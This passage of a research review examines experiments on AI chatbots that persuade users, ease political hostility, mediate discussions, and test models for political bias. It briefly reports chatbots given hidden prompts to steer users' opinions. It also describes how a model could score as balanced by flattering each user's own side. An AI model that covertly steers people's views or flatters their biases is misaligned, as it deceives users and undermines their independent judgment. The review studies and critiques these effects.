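| Receptive with questions vs. unreceptive | no significant difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive without questions vs. firefighters | no significant difference | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Receptive without questions vs. unreceptive | no significant difference | 0.55 | 0.33 |

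The unreceptive bot moved people's positions by 0.28 compared with the firefighters chat, almost exactly as much as the receptive bot that asked questions, so tone made no detectable difference to persuasion. Santoro and colleagues found a similar result for good listening by human canvassers.

An effect of this size is about 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 measure of extremity. Extremity fell by about 0.6 points on average across all groups, so even people who chatted about firefighters became more moderate. Some of that drop was probably chance, because the researchers followed up only on each person's most extreme answer. In the first experiment alone, the groups' positions did not differ significantly.

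Tone did affect feelings, but the 0.55 difference overstates how much the receptive bot warmed people. Less than half of it came from the receptive bot making people warmer than the firefighters chat did. The rest, roughly 0.3, came from the unreceptive bot making them colder. The receptive bot that asked no questions didn't make people warmer, so its whole advantage in warmth came from not making them colder. The character ratings complicate this a little, because they were about the same after the unreceptive bot as after the firefighters chat.

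If a blunt assistant annoyed Marta, she might think less of the people who actually oppose the tax. Avoiding that harm seems easier than creating warmth, which in these experiments required both questions and polite wording.

Participants who had talked with the receptive bot that asked questions were also more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them than those who had talked with the unreceptive bot (*d* = 0.29). Hruschka and Appel report no other comparison for this result, so the difference may exist because the unreceptive bot put people off political conversation. Participants copied the receptive bot's manner while talking to it, but when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more receptive than anyone else.

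According to *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, respectful counterarguments also made people more open to other views in an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. So did counterarguments that relied on evidence instead of emotion. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from a person's own party or the other one, or whether it signaled a willingness to compromise.

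### Asking without arguing

The receptive bots still argued against the user. In motivational interviewing, a technique from counseling, the interviewer instead asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) compared this technique with three ways of arguing. Its two experiments, run in May 2024, covered immigration (1,862 people) and the place of teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people).

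OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to move participants away from their starting position in one of four ways:

- It wrote a general argument.
- It wrote an argument tailored to the reader's background.
- It argued with the participant over six turns.
- It conducted a six-turn motivational interview, without introducing new arguments.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The three methods that used arguments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. The interview tended to have the weakest effect and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted it would be the most persuasive.

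Weak persuasion is an advantage for an assistant that is supposed to leave opinions alone, but an interview gives the user no new information. If Marta believes that the tax's opponents deny climate change, questions might make her notice that she has never met one who did, but she wouldn't learn from the questions what opponents believe instead.

The researchers also measured whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, participants moved closer to their opponents' position but didn't gain respect for them. Respect rose only in the education experiment, and only in the two versions with a conversation. In many of those conversations, GPT-4 argued for tolerance of diversity, so participants may have been responding to that particular argument.

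Persuasion and goodwill did not go together in Hruschka and Appel's experiments either. The unreceptive bot made people's positions more moderate but also made them colder toward their opponents. Marta, for example, could come to doubt the carbon tax and still think its opponents are selfish.

### Urging users toward the middle

Walter (2025) gave the chatbot a specific position to recommend in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint (keep support at its current level). The rest could talk for six minutes with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

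In the treatment group, the system prompt told the bot to lead people to the midpoint and gave it fact-checked arguments for moving there from either side. About 33% of the treatment group moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9% of the control group (*d* = 0.42), and the effect was still detectable a month later. Whether a company should push users toward the middle is debatable.

Walter calls the control group's bot neutral, but its prompt told it to make sure that users left "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance," to offer facts that supported their opinion, and to avoid any question that might raise doubts. The experiment therefore compared a bot that tried to persuade users with one that reinforced their opinions. Some of the difference between the groups may have arisen because the control bot kept people from shifting their views, as more of them might have done after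 talking with a bot that had no goal.

Walter also asked participants how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). After the conversation, participants whom the bot had urged toward the middle gave higher ratings than the control group. They felt no warmer toward people who disagreed with them, and were no more likely to think those people shared their moral values.

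This is weak evidence of a gain in felt understanding. The two groups' ratings already differed by about 2.5 points before the conversation, and Walter compared only the later ratings. Facts that all supported the user's side may also have lowered the control group's ratings by making opponents seem harder to understand.

A second experiment, in August 2025, did not repeat the gain. The topic was whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants talked with GPT-4o, some talked with a person from the other side, whom Walter had promised $1 for changing the participant's mind, and others read the same arguments on a page. Felt understanding fell in all three groups, by 2.7 points with the chatbot (not significant), 3.8 with the text and 4.6 with the human.

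A drop like this isn't necessarily bad. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment were far too confident about how well they knew each other's opinions. If Marta hears a serious objection she had never thought of, she may correctly decide that she understands the tax's opponents less well than she had supposed. Without a test of accuracy, nobody can tell whether she understands them better or worse than before she lowered her rating.

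### Is a conversation better than a page?

In the same experiment, a page of arguments moved people toward the middle at least as much as a conversation did. Their average distance from the middle of the seven-point scale fell by 0.24 points with the text, 0.14 with the chatbot and 0.10 with the human persuader, but the differences between the three were not significant. Every group received arguments, so the experiment can't show how much people would have moved without them.

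Learning something new predicted whether participants changed their minds, especially among those who trusted the source. Participants also enjoyed talking to the chatbot more than the alternatives and felt that it addressed their concerns better, but neither feeling predicted whether they changed their minds.

The chatbot also made more arguments than the human persuaders, a median of five per conversation compared with three. The more arguments it made in a conversation, the less the participant's opinion shifted. This might mean too many arguments irritate people, or only that stubborn people prompt a chatbot to keep arguing. Walter leans toward the first explanation and suggests the extra arguments added little new information.

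The page's strong result agrees with Argyle and colleagues' finding that a single message worked about as well as six turns of conversation. It seems to conflict with the New Haven deliberative poll, in which a briefing booklet changed few opinions until people discussed it. The results may differ because the online participants were paid to read a short page on the spot, and Walter checked that they had, while people can easily leave a booklet at home unread.

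A conversation with an AI may be more useful than an article for people who would otherwise avoid the subject. Kim, Dennis and Smith (2025), in *Conversational Agents Powered by Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Understanding*, had people either read an article or talk with an AI about a controversial issue. Among people who were uneasy about discussing politics with opponents, those who talked with the AI were more satisfied, felt that they had learned more, and were more willing to learn about the other side. Despite the paper's title, these results are evidence only that people felt they understood more.

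### Having the user argue

Some teachers have students argue for the side they oppose, on the theory that people are best at persuading themselves. In the experiment by Gamba and colleagues, people who argued against their own view became less hostile to the other side, which gives the theory some support. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) tried the exercise with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

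In one study, 527 Democrats and Republicans were asked to argue about a political issue, such as voting by mail or drilling for oil and gas. Of these, 469 imagined being at a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by a chatbot, stated an opinion that they had to argue against. They defended their own side if the acquaintance disagreed with them, and argued for the other side if it agreed. In half of the conversations the chatbot tried to win the debate, and in the other half it looked for common ground. The median conversation lasted about 16 minutes.

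Arguing the other side worked less well than defending one's own, contrary to what the researchers expected. Right after the conversation, people who had defended their own side showed a larger drop in affective polarization (*d* = 0.21) and had moved further toward the other side's position (*d* = 0.20).

This makes sense because the chatbot argued against whichever side the user took. When Marta defends the carbon tax, which she supports, she hears the case against it, but when she argues against the tax, she hears a fluent case for what she already believes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this discouraged people from reconsidering their views. The experiment therefore changed both the kind of exercise and which side's arguments people heard.

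Participants also rated how far they had taken the other side's perspective during the task, which the researchers call state empathy. It is another measure of felt understanding. To judge what the AI added, the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had written an essay alone, for either their own side or the other one:

- **Own side.** People who argued with the chatbot reported much more empathy than people who wrote an essay (*d* = 0.74).
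- **Other side.** People who argued with the chatbot reported less empathy than people who wrote an essay (*d* = −0.53).

Only 58 people wrote essays, and they were divided between the two sides, so both estimates are imprecise. The comparison for people's own side also favors the chatbot. Someone who writes an essay in favor of her own view doesn't hear from the other side at all, so almost any exchange with an opponent should increase her empathy more. The comparison for the other side is more interesting, because it suggests that arguing for the opposing view can work better without a chatbot.

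The benefit for polarization is less certain. People who defended their own side against the chatbot changed their positions more than people who wrote an essay (*d* = 0.43), but the extra drop in their affective polarization was not quite significant. They also ended up slightly less supportive of democratic norms than the essay writers. That measure could more easily detect harm than improvement, since 44% of answers before the task were already at the top of the scale.

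A friendlier bot made no significant difference to people defending their own side. Among those arguing the other side, it reduced affective polarization more than the bot that tried to win (*d* = 0.26), and they reported more empathy. However, 17% of the people assigned to argue the other side did not do so. The researchers kept them in the analysis, which probably understated the exercise's effect, although the results were similar without them. Exploratory results also suggest that arguing the other side may increase empathy after a delay.

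A chatbot could run this exercise in a way that none of these experiments tried. It could ask Marta for the three best reasons to oppose the tax and then, instead of rebutting them, tell her which ones real opponents give and which they would reject. She would have to do the thinking, as in an essay, but she would also find out where she was wrong.

Defending one's own side may also work less well when the aim is to persuade a real person. The 275 people whom Walter paid to change an opponent's mind rated their understanding of the other side lower after the conversation (61.3) than before it (67.5). They also felt slightly colder toward people who disagreed with them. They may have paid more attention to the bonus than to their partner's reasons, but the experiment can't show that.

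### Why people hear an AI out

People often dismiss an argument from a political opponent because they assume the opponent is biased and wants to win. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, suggest that people are less suspicious of an AI. Their four experiments, also summarized in *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, involved 2,061 people. In each experiment, all participants read the same message arguing against their own position. The researchers had prepared the message, but told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had.

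Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, an article from Stanford's business school, that people were more receptive to a message when they thought it came from an AI. They considered the AI less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. They were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more, and in the last experiment they were less hostile toward the other side.

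That trust is not always deserved. A hidden prompt instructed Walter's bot to persuade people. Tormala warns that people might be just as receptive to false information if they think it comes from an AI.

People also argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino (2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to change participants' minds, but some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in arguing with something they believed couldn't change its mind.

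If the same thing happens with political topics, this matters for understanding as well as persuasion. Marta might doubt that rural drivers would pay more, since the government could give the money back. If she says so, the chatbot can explain why many opponents don't trust the government to do that. Otherwise, she may accept the opponents' objection without understanding it. An assistant could invite her to object, much as the exercise with GPT-5.1 did by requiring people to argue.

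Other experiments cast doubt on a general advantage for AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that chatbots reduced such beliefs despite people's awareness that they were AI, not because of it, although it gives a good reason to expect an advantage, which is that people don't worry about losing face in front of a computer. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conspiracy beliefs weakened whether or not people recognized that they were talking to an AI. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position, but they may have guessed "AI" because they found the arguments good.

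Differences in subject may explain some of the disagreement. Someone who believes in a health conspiracy may have no reason to see a doctor as being on an opposing side, so an AI gains less from seeming neutral. Among partisans, the AI's advantage depends on it continuing to look neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model was less persuasive when the researchers first warned people that it was biased against their party.

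### Matching the method to the aim

These experiments suggest different methods for different aims. To make people's positions more moderate, a designer can present good arguments, and a written page may work as well as a conversation. To improve feelings toward opponents, the best-supported method is for the AI to disagree politely and ask questions. Letting users defend their own view against an AI that responds also looks promising, but having them argue the opposing side against an AI looks worse, at least right away. The experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and newer models may be more persuasive.

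None of this shows how to give Marta a more accurate picture of the tax's opponents. Hruschka and Appel, Zhu and colleagues, Walter, and Argyle and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what their opponents believe, or to state the opposing case for opponents to judge, as Brand and colleagues did. At most, they asked people to rate how well they understood the other side. Those ratings rose in one of Walter's experiments and fell in the other. Among the chatbot studies, the synthetic contact research by Lira Luttges and colleagues did check predictions against real answers, but it had no control group.

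The chatbots' arguments may also have differed from the opponents' own. GPT-4o-mini was told to produce counterarguments, which may not be the reasons most opponents hold. Marta might hear an economist's objection to how the tax treats imports, find it convincing, and conclude that this is what worries the man who drives 60 miles to work. She would then understand his opposition less well than before, even though she had learned a better argument against the tax.

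Nearly all of these chatbots were meant to change the user's mind, or at least to win an argument. An assistant meant to leave opinions alone would explain what opponents think and why, without recommending their view. These four sets of experiments did not include such an assistant, so they can't show whether explanation alone would improve understanding, or how much it would still change opinions.

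## Can an AI help two opponents talk to each other?

If Marta talks to the man who drives 60 miles to work, nobody has to invent his reasons for opposing the carbon tax. An AI can still help by suggesting politer wording, running the discussion, or drafting a statement that both might accept. But with an AI between them, each may read something the other didn't quite mean.

### Rewording messages

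The best-known test of AI rewording is Argyle and colleagues' experiment on gun regulation, run in October 2022 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant that intercepted their first message longer than four words, and then another on every other turn, however polite the message already was.

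The assistant offered three alternatives to the writer's message. One restated the partner's main point to show that the writer had understood it, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate without agreeing, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one, or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

In chats long enough for the assistant to make at least one suggestion, the partners of people who had it rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on a measure of respect for opponents' views, or about 6 points higher if the chat ran to its full length. The people who had the assistant didn't rate the conversation any higher, but their respect for opponents' views rose by nearly as much. The assistant had no detectable effect on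 anyone's views on gun policy. None of these measures tested whether people could describe their partner's view.

Later tools often combine rewording with other kinds of help, which makes it hard to tell what the rewording contributes. *Beyond argumentation*, a study with 5,000 participants, compared several kinds of AI help on a platform for online deliberation. On gun restrictions related to mental health, an AI that prompted people to spell out their arguments moderated extreme positions more than one that helped with emotions or one that corrected grammar. An assistant that only improves the tone may therefore be better if the aim is not to change opinions. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that the platform came into use in city proceedings in Washington, D.C., in July 2025.

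### Writing a statement for the group

An AI can also write a statement on behalf of everyone in a discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A group of about five people takes some 15 minutes to discuss a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

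1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes of equal weight and uses the result to choose which statements the group will see.
4. The members rank those statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
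5. The system writes revised statements that take the critiques into account. The members rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revision.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each group to mediate. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, although they had some training and could earn a bonus. The machine's statements were longer, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time.

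The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises its score by 40, so the average change is equivalent to about one person switching sides in every fifth group. Scores didn't change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

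The machine included minority opinions in its statements rather than producing agreement by ignoring them. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revisions. People's own positions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

The researchers also ran the process with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

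### Agreement is not understanding

Suppose Marta and the driver both endorse the statement "A carbon tax must be fair to people who have no choice but to drive." Marta is thinking of a rebate, and the driver of an exemption for gasoline. They agree on the wording, but each now has a less accurate idea of what the other wants.

Groups can easily miss a disagreement like this. In *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to ask questions that bring out hidden disagreements, tried it on transcripts of 18 real working meetings, and had participants judge whether the disagreements were genuine. A mediator could similarly ask Marta and the driver what "fair" would require.

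The Habermas Machine gives its users little practice in understanding one another. They write in private and read the machine's statements instead of each other's words, and the model, rather than the users, has to predict what each person would accept. Participants who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, but they may have learned more about what the others thought. Tessler and colleagues report participants' endorsements and positions, but not whether they could explain each other's views.

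According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people reason together freely. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine also teaches participants nothing about the issue. It can't check facts either, so if everyone in a group believes something false, the statement may well repeat it.

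Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement they still have. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up, describes statements that cover both what a group agrees on and what it doesn't. Such a statement would help Marta more, particularly if it gave the driver's reasons in words he had approved.

*Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, who otherwise still have to read, write and return to the discussion. That would save time, but if Marta's representative talks to the driver's, Marta and the driver still haven't talked to each other.

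### Automated moderators

Other systems let people speak for themselves and automate only the moderator. Stanford's online platform runs video discussions for groups of about ten. It gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time, prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and asks the group whether it has covered the arguments before moving on. One reason to automate the job is that some human moderators add their own opinions even after many training sessions, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's account of a talk by Stanford's Alice Siu.

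*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports on a 2021 deliberative poll about climate and energy that used the platform, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Of the 27 proposals that most divided the parties, opinions on 22 changed significantly compared with the control group. Republicans moved the most, and their support for many climate action proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear plants.

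That poll had no groups with human moderators, but an experiment in Finland did. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. Opinions shifted in the same direction in all three settings, according to Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*. Each setting had too few people to rule out a modest difference, but the results suggest that software can keep a discussion in order without losing much of the effect on opinions. The experiment can't show whether automated moderation is as good for understanding opponents, and turns of 45 seconds leave little time for the stories that help explain why someone holds a view.

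A moderator that does more than manage turns has more chances to annoy people. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared two AI facilitators in about 900 live sessions. One had been trained to judge when to step in, and it wrote an average of 144 words per session, compared with 203 for the other. Participants praised its patience and neutrality. A common complaint about AI facilitation was that it followed up with some people and not others. But only 3.1% more participants had no complaints about the quieter facilitator than about the other.

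An AI can also raise arguments that nobody in the group has made. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot doing this widened the range of arguments even when participants knew it was an AI. Such a bot could help if everyone in Marta's group lives in a city and takes the train, but then the AI is again speaking for people who aren't there.

### Students who disagree

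The philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella created Sway, a free chat platform that pairs students who disagree about a topic chosen by their instructor, such as abortion or immigration. Cullen and DiBella explain in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that an AI called Guide joins every chat to ask hard questions, point out hidden assumptions and supply facts. When a student writes something unconstructive, the software also suggests better wording. Students can dismiss the suggestion, but Guide then intervenes, so they have less freedom to refuse than the people who discussed guns.

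Heterodox Academy, which promotes open inquiry at universities and helped develop Sway, reports in its overview *Sway* (2026) that more than 11,000 students have used the platform. Of the students who started at one end of the opinion scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23%.

The second figure is more informative. If 100 students start at an extreme and 56 of them leave it, but the total falls only to 77, then 33 other students must have moved to an extreme (assuming both figures define "extreme" the same way). Students simply answering a little differently the second time would produce a lot of movement in both directions. The net drop of 23% is harder to explain that way, but the overview has no control group to show how much of it the conversations caused.

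Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway* reports that students' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer together on a seven-point scale, but this finding has the same problem. Sway pairs students because their answers differ, so some pairs would be closer the second time by chance. More than 80% of students reported a better impression of their classmates afterward, although students may be generous when they rate a class assignment.

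The evidence that Guide seems fair is stronger. Of more than 3,500 students, 87% agreed that it treated both sides with equal respect. In a separate test, over 600 politically diverse Americans read transcripts and saw no bias toward either side, but they noticed bias when researchers had added it on purpose.

After each chat, Sway quizzes students on how well they understood their partner's arguments, which most of the chatbot experiments did not do. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that Sway defines success as understanding the other person's reasoning, not changing anyone's mind. Yet Heterodox Academy's two documents report results on opinions, comfort and respect, not quiz scores. Cullen says that close to half of participants are surprised by the quality of the other side's reasons. This is encouraging, but it reflects how well participants feel they understand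 the other side. Quiz scores would be more convincing, especially if the partner graded the answers.

### Whose words are they?

An assistant that makes a message more polite can also make it less accurate. Suppose the driver writes, "This tax would put me out of work," and accepts the suggestion "I have some concerns about how this might affect commuters." Marta is less likely to take offense, but she doesn't learn that he expects to lose his job, which was his most important point. Argyle and colleagues checked that rewording did not change the topics people discussed, but that check would miss this change because both versions are about the same topic. The rewordings people accepted also contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals, so some writers may have seemed less certain, or closer to their partner's view, than they were.

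Rewording can also hide differences between people. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) compared texts before and after language models rewrote them. People who are easily distressed used slightly more emotional words in their original texts (a correlation of 0.13), but after three models rephrased the texts, the correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.09. This link was weak to begin with, and not every link of this kind weakened.

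Letting the writer approve each change is a partial safeguard. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), 80 people received suggestions from an AI coach during a conversation, and some of the coaches were deliberately biased. About 43% of participants rejected or ignored suggestions that seemed inappropriate or biased, and 70% commented that the coach was steering them. So people do notice bad advice, but many may still follow it, particularly if it is subtle.

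The recipient has no such check. When a message restates Marta's view well, she will probably conclude that the driver has understood her, but he may only have clicked to accept the AI's wording. She may then give him, and perhaps the tax's opponents in general, credit for courtesy that the software added. He deserves some of it, because he chose to send the polite version. The problem is probably small in Sway, where the software flagged fewer than 0.4% of messages as unconstructive, so most of the courtesy was the students' own. It matters more when an assistant rewords every other message. Labeling reworded messages would be more honest but might make them less effective.

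People who rely on an assistant to stay polite may also get less practice at being polite on their own. One reader of Cullen and DiBella's article objected that students would learn to disagree only in text, protected from what makes disagreement hard in person. Cullen replied that much of students' work and social life happens in text, and that the alternative to Sway is usually a large class with no such discussions, not one with 15 more teaching assistants. He and DiBella expect the skills to carry over to other settings and plan to test this. There is some reason to doubt that they will, since the receptive manner people copied from Hruschka and Appel's chatbot did not carry over.

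An assistant probably helps more if it asks Marta to restate the driver's view herself and then asks him whether she got it right. She has to think about what he said, and both of them find out whether she has understood him. If the assistant writes the restatement for her, she can send it without thinking.

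## What do today's assistants do to users' views?

If Marta wonders why anyone opposes a carbon tax, she will probably ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the company's default settings, rather than a research chatbot with special instructions. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have published rules for how their assistants should handle political questions, along with tests of how well the assistants follow them. Most of the evidence on how the answers affect users comes from outside researchers.

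### The developers' rules

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists Anthropic's rules for its assistant, Claude. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should be accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. When a user asks for the best case for a view, Claude should for most views be able to make it well enough to pass the ideological Turing test. For example, it should be able to describe opposition to a carbon tax in terms that an opponent who drives 60 miles to work would accept as his own.

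The system prompt in Anthropic's own app repeats these rules, and the company also trains Claude by rewarding answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Another includes the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model with this second trait would not push Marta to question her opinion of the tax, but if it took the trait too far, it might also fail to correct her false belief that the tax's opponents deny climate change.

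Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* takes precedence over these rules, and the company calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude should, under the constitution, treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigor. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

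OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI instructs models to help users make their own best decisions, be objective by default and not steer users with an agenda, as the company explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion among the rules. The spec also forbids steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting perspectives, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

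Many of these rules are only defaults. OpenAI lets users and other companies override most of its guidelines, and Anthropic doesn't require companies that build on Claude to follow its standards of balance. Marta could therefore get a balanced answer in one app and a one-sided answer from the same model in another. OpenAI does forbid developers to present a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises that OpenAI will never use system messages to intentionally make ChatGPT less objective.

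### How the companies test for balance

Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains similar requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for Democratic health care policy and one to argue for Republican policy. Another AI model then compares the answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points, the tested model scores poorly.

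| Model | Date of results | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5, no system prompt | September 2026 | 94.9% |
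| Claude Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | September 2026 | 98.3% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the models ran with different settings and Anthropic has updated the test since 2025. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5.1's improvement over Mythos 5 to fairer handling of requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to be convinced of one. Mythos 5.1 also refused fewer of the political prompts (2.1%, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5).

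A model could score well on even-handedness by flattering everyone equally. If an assistant writes Marta a strong essay for the carbon tax and the driver an equally strong one against it, the two essays are balanced, but each person reads only their own side. Anthropic separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views. In November 2025 the highest score was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1. A higher score isn't always better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats in it.

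OpenAI's test looks for this kind of flattery more directly. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, and each topic comes in five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One of the milder questions resembles Marta's: "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" A model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

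- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI reports in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. All the models were nearly objective when the question was neutral or slightly slanted. They did worse on charged questions, especially liberal ones, and amplifying the user's slant was one of the three most common faults.

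OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But people rarely ask ChatGPT politically slanted questions, so the figure would be tiny even if a fair number of the answers to those questions were biased.

Both companies use AI models as graders. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their judgments of even-handedness, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a slant. Ordinary users are more critical. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. However, a partisan user may see even an accurate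 answer as slanted.

These tests also don't compare a model's account of a group with what the group's members believe. An assistant that gave Marta four well-written objections to the tax could get an excellent grade even if three of them were objections that hardly any opponents held.

### Opinions move, but the parties stay apart

Hewitt and colleagues studied how ordinary models affect users' opinions, which graders' ratings of balance don't measure. They measured people's opinions before and after conversations with the models, and compared the changes with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals.

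The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics, which covered 65 proposals in total. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers asked the models only to act as discussion partners, not to persuade. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

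Afterward, 44% of the people who had discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by about one point on average, although some of that movement is just people answering a little differently the second time. Proposals that had gained support in a deliberative poll also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, but not in the control group. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 well below the others for qualities such as enjoyment.

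Hewitt and colleagues find this encouraging. A deliberative poll changes opinions through balanced information and discussion with opponents, so they argue that influence in the same direction is more likely to be good for users. Comparing the directions is a sensible first check, but two processes can push opinion the same way for different reasons. Also, about half the proposals were about how AI chatbots should behave, and the companies that make the chatbots have an interest in that subject. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls, but in Dallas the parties had moved closer together on every polarized immigration proposal.

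The resemblance to deliberative polls ends with the gap between the parties. It shrank by an average of 0.31 points in the original polls but rose by 0.03 after the chatbot conversations, a change too small to distinguish from zero. An invented example shows how opinion can move in the same direction as in a poll without the parties coming closer. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal to build nuclear plants at 5 and Republicans rate it at 7:

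| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| After a deliberative poll | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 1 |
| After talking with a chatbot | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

Support rises in both cases, but only the poll brings the parties closer.

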